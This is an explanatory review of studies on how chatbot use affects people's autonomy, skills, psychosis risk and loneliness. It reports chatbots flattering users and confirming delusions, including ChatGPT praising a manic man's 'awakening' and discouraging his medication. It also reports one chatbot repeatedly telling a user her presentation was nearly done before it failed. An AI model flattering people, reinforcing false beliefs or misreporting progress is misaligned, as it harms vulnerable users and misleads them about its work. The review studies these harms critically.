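Losing confidence may lead writers to ask for a rewrite, so the study does not establish that asking for feedback protects confidence. Someone who feels they are losing control of the essay with ten minutes left has good reason to ask the chatbot to rewrite it. Park and colleagues also had no group writing without AI, so part of the fall in confidence may reflect the difficulty of the essay and the time limit. The best essays earned a bonus, which gave people another reason to hand over the writing if they thought the chatbot wrote better. The study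 also did not compare heavy users with light ones.

Writers can also feel that an opinion is their own when it came partly from the software. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote with a language model that favoured one side of an argument. Their texts moved towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Ownership ratings could not detect this influence, because someone who has been persuaded will sincerely say the opinion is theirs.

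### Standing by one's choices

Psychologists mostly measure autonomy with questionnaires based on *self-determination theory*, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others to do well. Respondents rate, for example, whether their decisions reflect what they really want and whether they feel capable at what they do. Zhao and colleagues used such a questionnaire in their trial of regular ChatGPT users. Participants reported greater autonomy and competence two weeks after the longer break, but not at the end of the break itself.

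Surveys of students have had mixed results. In *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026), students said that chatbots helped them most by making them feel less incompetent. They reported a more moderate gain in autonomy and the smallest gain in connection with others. But *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites a study in which undergraduates who often used chatbots reported less autonomy in their learning than those who rarely did. It cites another study in which frequent use was associated with more confidence and more dependence on technology.

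Both results can be true because the first survey asked students what chatbots had done for them, while the second compared frequent users with infrequent ones. A student who was failing statistics may correctly report that ChatGPT made him feel more capable, yet still feel less in control of his learning than a classmate who never needed it.

Confidence is also a poor guide to competence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped working with it. They might therefore score higher on a competence scale even if their judgements were no better.

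People can take advice without losing autonomy if they weigh the reasons for it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It also cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly, so at least some of them were paying attention to the reasons.

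### Signs of lost judgement in real conversations

Questionnaires depend on users noticing that something is wrong. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain, who worked at Anthropic, and two outside colleagues instead looked for warning signs in conversations with Claude. They call a person *disempowered* in a situation if the person's beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values.

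A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They defined three kinds and graded each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Kind of potential | What might go wrong | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
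| Value judgement distortion | Claude's values replace the user's | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude |
| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

If Lena asks Claude whether her sister is a narcissist and Claude says yes, that is potential reality distortion, because Lena's side of the story isn't enough to establish that. If she asks Claude to write a message breaking off contact and sends it unchanged, that is potential action distortion, though nothing has gone wrong if the message says what she means.

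The sample was 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one graded the rest. The researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations to protect users' privacy.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate cases were more common, and rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds, compared with roughly 5% of those about health or society and under 1% of those about software.

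In a smaller number of conversations, the harm seemed to have happened already. In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had done something that they then recognised did not fit their values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such sign that users' value judgements had been distorted, but this would be harder to spot because a person who has absorbed someone else's values has no reason to complain.

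Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. That reasoning covers missed cases but not false alarms, which can greatly inflate the count of something so rare. If the grading model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those errors would make up 0.05% of all conversations, or two-thirds of the cases found. In a check against human judgements, the model's grade was within one level of the human grade more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a grader that always chose one level too high would pass the same test.

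The study also can't show how heavy users fare, because it treats every conversation separately. Fifty worrying conversations could come from fifty people or from one. Conversations with signs of dependence on Claude more often had disempowerment potential, but the same model graded both from the same transcript. A conversation in which a user asks Claude what to do before every small step could count towards both.

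### Users liked many of these conversations

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment and across subjects.

People may enjoy being agreed with, as they did in the sycophancy experiments, or they may be grateful for a clear answer when they are distressed. The ratings can't show whether the same users would have preferred a more cautious reply. They do show that users give lower ratings only for harm they notice. Conversations in which someone had acted against their values received far fewer thumbs up than average, while those in which someone had adopted a false belief received more than average.

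This matters because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which score replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to prompt Claude to take over a user's judgement. Picking the replies it scored highest barely changed how common disempowering replies were. So the model did not favour such replies the way users seem to, but it did little to discourage them either.

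Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though they stayed below 10%. The rise was steepest around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. Part of the rise came from more conversations about personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, people may have stopped leaving ratings to complain about technical problems, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones.

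### Working without the chatbot

Ability is easier to test than autonomy, because researchers can take the chatbot away and see what people do. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did this in three experiments with 1,222 Americans. They randomly assigned some participants to solve problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others to work alone. The chatbot already had each solution, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on unaided.

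Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers had no penalty and pay was fixed, so the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (could be chance) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

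The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all. But in the AI group, those people could pass by copying answers, so 97% of that group stayed in the analysis, compared with only 74% of the others. The AI group therefore kept more of its weakest members.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the chatbot appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 SD, which over three problems is about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was no longer clear. An average of the second and third experiments, weighted toward the more precise one, puts the increase in skipping at about 0.17 SD, which is small.

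People who had the chatbot may have missed some practice rather than lost any ability. The others had just worked through 11 fraction problems by themselves, and they saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Someone who copies 11 answers learns much less in the same quarter of an hour. The distinction hardly matters for a pupil learning fractions, since missed practice means slower learning, but an accountant who has known fractions for thirty years loses nothing by missing a few minutes of practice.

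In the second experiment, scores on the final problems varied with how people had used the chatbot. The 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the people who never had a chatbot. The 12% who had left the chatbot alone solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without one, although both had worked unaided. People who ignored an available chatbot were probably better at fractions or keener to do them, and the same may be true of those who only wanted hints. The three easy problems given beforehand were too few to rule out such differences.

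Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Working something out themselves may feel slow once AI has answered in seconds, and people who never struggle through a problem don't find out that they could have solved it. The experiments tested neither idea. Skipping a fraction problem in a paid online task is also weak evidence of whether someone would give up on a job application or on resolving a quarrel with a friend.

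The participants had the chatbot for a few minutes and took the test straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Studies of longer use have mostly involved students. Liu and colleagues cite two such trials. In one, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, secondary school pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed to tutor them instead of handing over answers reduced the harm. The other, by André Barcaui, found lasting losses after undergraduates did coursework with AI.

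Skilled adults may lose ability too. In a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, the rate at which doctors found tumours during colonoscopies without AI fell by about six percentage points in the three months after their clinics introduced it. The study had no random assignment, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The software was also an image detector, not a chatbot.

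Evidence about heavy users is mostly self-reported. In a 2025 survey of 666 people by Michael Gerlich, those who used AI tools more rated their own critical thinking lower, and their habit of handing mental work to the tools largely accounted for the link. Some of the young adults described earlier who called themselves dependent on chatbots also thought their skills were fading. They may be right, but people who already doubt their judgement have more reason to ask a chatbot. A break like the one in the trial by Zhao and colleagues would be a good time to test what heavy users can do alone.

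### When handing work over is a free choice

People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer steer by the stars but have satellite navigation. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on that judgement. They also don't treat deference as a problem in itself, since people sensibly defer to doctors.

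Liu and colleagues are more worried about lost skills, because some skills are the foundation for others. A child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, and may never know enough mathematics to choose which parts to delegate.

Both positions are reasonable, and they conflict less than they seem to. Delegating a task is a free choice when the person could recognize a bad result and could take the task back or give it to someone else. Lena can let ChatGPT word an email to her landlord because she knows what she wants to say and will notice if the draft means something else. If she can no longer tell good career advice from bad, she also can't judge whether to ask ChatGPT for it.

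Many daily users feel that delegating to AI gives them more control over their lives. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. They collected video diaries, interviewed participants for about two hours in their homes and offices, and often went through participants' recent chats with them. Most participants mainly used ChatGPT. The researchers used "agency" to mean the capacity to shape one's life, which is broader than the feeling of having caused something.

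Participants most often reported a stronger sense of control over their thinking and choices. A father in Singapore had known nothing about support for his autistic son. After learning from a chatbot what to ask the clinicians, he said, "I no longer feel that I'm out of control." A woman there credited AI with improving how she spoke and wrote at work, and with the respect and higher pay that followed. Others said AI helped them organize their thoughts or understand their feelings.

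These gains kept people using chatbots even after serious failures. One American business owner relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in larger matters, including leaving a religious cult.

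The same people often had doubts. One American who was delighted with AI's help in analysing data caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. Another kept redrafting her work emails with ChatGPT because she believed it wrote far better than she could, though she had doubted herself long before she used it. Some participants noticed no change in their sense of control. People who felt more capable in their own lives rarely felt more able to influence AI's effects on society.

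Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, or may come with a loss of skills that people will need later. Google funded the study and employed several of the researchers. The 51 participants were not typical users, since they had taken up AI unusually early and used it every day. Even so, the study provides the most detailed evidence here about daily chatbot users, and the father's account describes something that a fractions test would not detect. Like surveys of current users, the study left out people who had tried a chatbot and given it up.

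## Which users are most at risk?

Young adults with possible early signs of psychosis use chatbots unusually often, and people who turn to chatbots to manage their feelings report more problematic use. Lonely people may get more comfort from a chatbot than others do, but some come to depend on it. Nearly all of this evidence shows who uses chatbots heavily or reports problems, and it rarely shows whether chatbots caused the problems.

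### How an average can hide harm

Suppose that a month of daily chatbot use made one person in 100 much lonelier, by 2 SD, and had no effect on the other 99. Average loneliness would then rise by

0.01 × 2 = 0.02 SD.

A trial would need nearly 80,000 people to have a good chance of detecting such a small difference. The UK trial of warm and cold chatbots, with 2,028 people, found no difference in emotional health, give or take 0.05 SD. It therefore cannot rule out that warm chatbots worsened the emotional health of one person in 40 by 2 SD. Its averages also could not show that some participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

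Even a harm that affected only 1% of users would matter, because 1% of a billion users is 10 million people. But a small average effect is not evidence that a badly harmed minority exists. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, finds that researchers have documented dependence and displacement in some groups of users but have not measured how much of either chatbots cause in the whole population. To learn about rare harms, researchers need other sources, such as company records, hospital notes and surveys of people who are already vulnerable.

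### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company was looking for people whose attachment seemed to come at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that month, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), so the estimate amounts to

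0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people.

By the same calculation, the 0.07% who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania came to about 560,000 people. Some users showed more than one kind of sign, so the two figures can't be added together. People became psychotic or manic before chatbots existed, so the 560,000 must include many who would have been ill anyway.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates considerably. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical million users, 0.15% of whom are emotionally attached, and a detector that catches 90% of the attached users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. These error rates are invented, as the company's announcement gives none.

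| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally attached | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not attached | 999 | 997,501 | 998,500 |
| Total | 2,349 | 997,651 | 1,000,000 |

When this detector flags someone, it is right only about 57% of the time:

1,350 / 2,349 ≈ 0.57.

There are so many false alarms because unattached users outnumber attached ones by more than 600 to one. If the company counted every flag, it would report that 0.23% of users were attached, over 50% more than the true figure. For psychosis or mania, at a rate of 0.07%, only 39% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

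Whether this is good enough depends on what the company does next. Suggesting a break would do little harm to the 999 people flagged by mistake, but locking their accounts would give them good reason to complain.

### Early signs of psychosis

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. People may hear voices that nobody else hears, or have *delusions*, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. Psychotic disorders often begin between the late teens and mid-twenties, when people are also especially likely to use chatbots.

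*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) analysed survey responses collected in July 2025 from 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. Participants reported which of 21 unusual experiences they had had and how much these had distressed them. The researchers classed the 28% with the highest scores as being at elevated risk of psychosis. This classification is a reason for a doctor to look more closely, not a diagnosis. Psychotic disorders affect far fewer than 28% of people, so most of this group will probably never develop one.

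About nine in ten people in both groups had used generative AI. The table compares the users.

| | Elevated risk (241 people) | Low risk (605 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Start six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Usually chat for more than 30 minutes at a time | 13.3% | 10.4% (gap could be chance) |
| See AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
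| See AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| See AI as a romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% |

People at elevated risk had 2.56 times the odds of using a chatbot several times a day (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 3.83). But very frequent use is a poor way to identify them, because 60 of the 113 people who used chatbots that often were at low risk.

Buck and Maheux also asked about 16 experiences with AI that resemble delusions. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of the elevated-risk group agreed with each statement, compared with 2.8% to 14.7% of the low-risk group. For example, 24.1% of those at elevated risk said AI helped them make sense of secret messages meant only for them, which is hard to interpret innocently.

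Other statements are more ambiguous. The one people agreed with most describes AI as an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which some people might accept as a political opinion. Someone who had asked ChatGPT how advertisers track her phone might truthfully agree that AI helps her learn how people are monitoring her. The two questionnaires also overlap, so a person who reports suspicious thoughts on one will tend to report them on the other, whether or not a chatbot has encouraged those thoughts.

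None of this shows that chatbots cause psychosis. A student who has begun to suspect his flatmates of plotting against him might open ChatGPT ten times a day because he is frightened and it always answers. Poor sleep or a lonely first year at university could also cause strange experiences and leave more time for chatting. Buck and Maheux surveyed people only once, and their odds ratios don't adjust for such differences. They also point out that these conversations could do good. A chatbot might gently question the student's suspicion and encourage him to see a doctor, or it might help him build a case against his flatmates.

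In one survey, people who had used AI scored only slightly higher for psychosis risk than those who never had (13.9 vs. 13.1), a difference that could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that ordinary use causes psychotic experiences in many people. But only 106 participants had never used AI, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

### What doctors have seen

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis.

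In 18 of the 28 patients, the chatbot appeared to have amplified existing symptoms. In six it had become the subject of the delusion, and in only three it seemed to have triggered symptoms in someone previously healthy. Most of the patients had been treated for mental health problems before, but 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with only three of the 17 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned harmless use of AI, such as looking up recipes. Perhaps people are easier to sway when they have never had a delusion before and don't recognise what is happening. Doctors may also ask more about daily life, including chatbot use, when a patient first becomes psychotic.

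The 0.013% is probably too low, since a chatbot appears in a patient's notes only if somebody mentions it and the doctor writes it down. It is also a share of all mental health patients, most of whom presumably had no psychosis, so the share among psychotic patients must be higher. The figure measures something different from OpenAI's, though Bergson and colleagues write that the two converge. OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, whatever the cause, while the hospital study covered more than three years and counted patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened.

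Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared in the records after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. That fits the idea that flattery reinforces delusions, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing at the same time.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who became manic after taking several recreational drugs. He hardly slept for a week and came to believe that his brain had been perfected. He also had long conversations with ChatGPT and later gave his doctors a transcript.

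The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it mostly praised his supposed awakening, played down the possibility that he was manic and discouraged him from taking his prescribed medicine, which he at first refused. He recovered over the following weeks, when he was treated in hospital, stopped using drugs and agreed to stay off ChatGPT. Because these happened together, nobody can tell how much giving up the chatbot helped.

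Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. They have stronger evidence that the chatbot interfered with his care, because he cited its advice when he refused the medicine. He recalled ignoring his family, friends and doctors as he grew attached to it. When he later gave a different chatbot the same prompt, it suggested seeing a doctor.

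In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that delusions can grow when a vulnerable person talks intensively to a chatbot that agrees too readily and sometimes makes things up. This is plausible and fits the man's transcript. But *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, stresses that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the reported cases can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

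*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on conversations from 19 people who volunteered because they said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Their logs can therefore show how delusional spirals develop, but not how common they are. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests other chatbots using transcripts from 18 people who had been through such spirals. It finds that current models still behave in ways associated with them, so the risk did not disappear when companies replaced GPT-4o.

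### What people want from a chatbot

Users' reasons for turning to a chatbot might be an early sign of problematic use. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) tested this with 114 American adults. In August 2024, participants rated how much they used AI for information, fun, company and escape from their problems. A year later, they completed a version of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale.

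People with stronger motives of any kind for using AI reported more problematic use a year later. They scored 0.37 points higher on the five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in overall motivation. The coefficient was largest for company (0.33) and smallest for information (0.20), but the study was too small to show that one motive mattered more than another.

How people used AI seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60% of the link between motives and problematic use, while frequency accounted for 18%. The pattern held even for people who wanted information. Suh and colleagues suggest watching for changes in use, such as when someone who signs up for help with tax forms later starts asking ChatGPT what to do about his marriage.

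But they asked about emotional use only in the final survey, so they did not observe the drift itself. Turning to a chatbot when one feels helpless also counts towards the problematic use score, which explains some of the link between emotional use and problematic use. They did not measure problematic use in 2024 either, so some participants may already have had the problem when they described their motives.

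Only seven of the 114 participants scored above the middle of the problematic use scale, and people who had reported a mental health condition were less likely to return for the final survey. The results therefore mostly distinguish people with no problem from people with a slight one.

An earlier experiment with the same participants gives some evidence about whether emotional conversations with a chatbot cause problematic use. In 2024, researchers assigned some of them to five weeks of daily conversations with a chatbot on social and emotional subjects, while the others used AI as usual. A year later, the two groups did not clearly differ in problematic use. This is mildly reassuring about a few weeks of such conversations, but a study of this size could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

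In the study by Suh and colleagues, older participants reported more problematic use than younger ones. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, the link between daily AI use and depression was strongest in midlife. These findings give little support for assuming that younger adults are always the most at risk. But Suh and colleagues had only three participants under 26, and none of them was a child.

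### Adolescents

Teenagers might be more vulnerable than adults because they are still learning to control their emotions and to get on with other people. Many mental disorders also begin at this age. But few studies have followed teenagers' chatbot use over time.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* found that Chinese adolescents who were more anxious or depressed later became more dependent on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. The wish to escape and the wish for company accounted for much of the link, and both also predicted problematic use in American adults. If this holds elsewhere, a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot may be more a sign of distress than a cause of it.

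The same review cites a study in which adolescents who had trouble planning and controlling their impulses were more likely to use AI and found it more useful for schoolwork. A chatbot may help a student who struggles to start essays, but it may also leave her with less practice at starting them herself.

The best recent American figures on young people come from McBain and colleagues' survey of 12- to 21-year-olds. Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 5.8% did so daily or almost daily. That is about 1% of Americans in this age range, or nearly half a million people. The estimate is rough, because only about ten of the people surveyed would have asked that often.

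Girls and young women had about twice the odds of having asked for such advice as boys and young men. Those aged 18 to 21 had 3.65 times the odds of those aged 12 to 14. Mental health problems are more common among girls and older teenagers, which may explain both differences. Asking for advice is not harmful in itself. It is more worrying that most of these young people had told nobody, because a parent might not find out if the advice was bad.

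### Do lonely people gain most or lose most?

Lonely people have more to gain from a chatbot's company, and perhaps more to lose if it replaces friends they might have made. The Guangzhou survey of older adults provides some of the strongest evidence that they gain. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* covers 427 people aged 60 and over, surveyed in spring 2026. Of these, 168 had used AI in the past three months for company, reassurance or sharing their feelings. The table shows the average loneliness that the researchers' model predicts for people at the sample's lower quartile, median and upper quartile of human contact. Loneliness scores range from 3 to 9.

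| Contact with family and friends (0–30) | Loneliness without AI companionship | Loneliness with AI companionship | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.7 | 5.1 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 6.0 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 4.7 | −0.7 |

Among people who didn't use AI for company, those with little human contact were much lonelier than those with more, but among people who did, the difference was small. The chatbot seems to have made up for a lack of friends and relatives.

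The size of the gap is a reason for doubt. At an average level of contact it was about 1.2 points, or 0.7 SD, far larger than any lasting benefit of a chatbot in the randomised trials described earlier. Users may have been less lonely to begin with. An 80-year-old curious enough to try talking to an app may also be more likely to chat to neighbours. The researchers adjusted for education, health, bereavement and confidence with smartphones, but they did not know how lonely anyone had been before.

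About a quarter of users had someone to help them operate the app, and the company these helpers provided could also have skewed the results. But when the researchers left these users out, the pattern became slightly stronger.

Among the users, those who depended more on the chatbot were lonelier. Each extra point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence went with 0.75 points more loneliness, while how often people used the chatbot made no clear difference. Putting this together with the average gap between users and non-users gives

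1.175 / 0.752 ≈ 1.6 points.

As a rough guide, a user would have to score 4.3 out of 5 for dependence, about 1.6 points above the average, to be as lonely as a similar person who didn't use AI for company. Few users were that dependent. Dependence may have made some users lonelier, but lonely people also have more reason to become dependent.

Loneliness might also make a satisfying chatbot harder to give up. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China who used AI companions such as Xingye and Replika. Participants rated how far talking to the AI made them feel free to be themselves, accepted and capable. Those who felt this more strongly were also more dependent on the AI, and the link was stronger among lonelier people. Scoring one standard deviation higher on these feelings was associated with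 scoring 0.41 standard deviations higher on dependence among people who were very lonely, and 0.23 higher among those who were not.

The evidence for that result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among the 583 people who mainly used one of the five named companion products, the extra effect of loneliness was smaller and could be due to chance. It was strongest among the 83 who used something else. Loneliness alone was barely linked to dependence once the researchers accounted for how satisfying and how human-like people found the AI.

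The researchers found a similar pattern for *attachment anxiety*, the fear that loved ones will leave. The survey can't show that anxious people became dependent because a chatbot never seems to tire of them, though that explanation is plausible. The measures also overlap. Feeling that the AI "really understands me as a person" counted towards dependence, so a user who simply found the companion perceptive would score higher.

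In the American study of motives, people who were lonely in 2024 were no more likely than others to report problematic use a year later, but people who were lonely in 2025 reported more of it that year. Loneliness may contribute most to problematic use while it lasts, or problematic use may make people lonelier. The study had only 114 participants, so it could also have missed a weak link between earlier loneliness and later problematic use.

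Other findings conflict with the idea that isolated people gain most. Among the Character.AI users described earlier, seeking company from a chatbot did not seem to make up for having few people to confide in. Among Chinese vocational students, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness mainly for those who already had strong support from family and friends.

Age may explain part of the disagreement. A student who spends the evening with a chatbot could have spent it with people down the corridor, but a widow who can't manage the stairs may have had no other company that day. Lonely people may also differ enough that some gain the most from chatbots and others lose the most. One widower might chat to an app over breakfast and still go to his son's for lunch on Sundays, while another might stop answering the phone because the app is easier to talk to.

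A trial could test this by recruiting isolated older people and randomly assigning them to a companion chatbot, a weekly call from a volunteer, or neither. After six months, the researchers would need to check whether the chatbot group had become less lonely on average and whether a few of its members were doing much worse.
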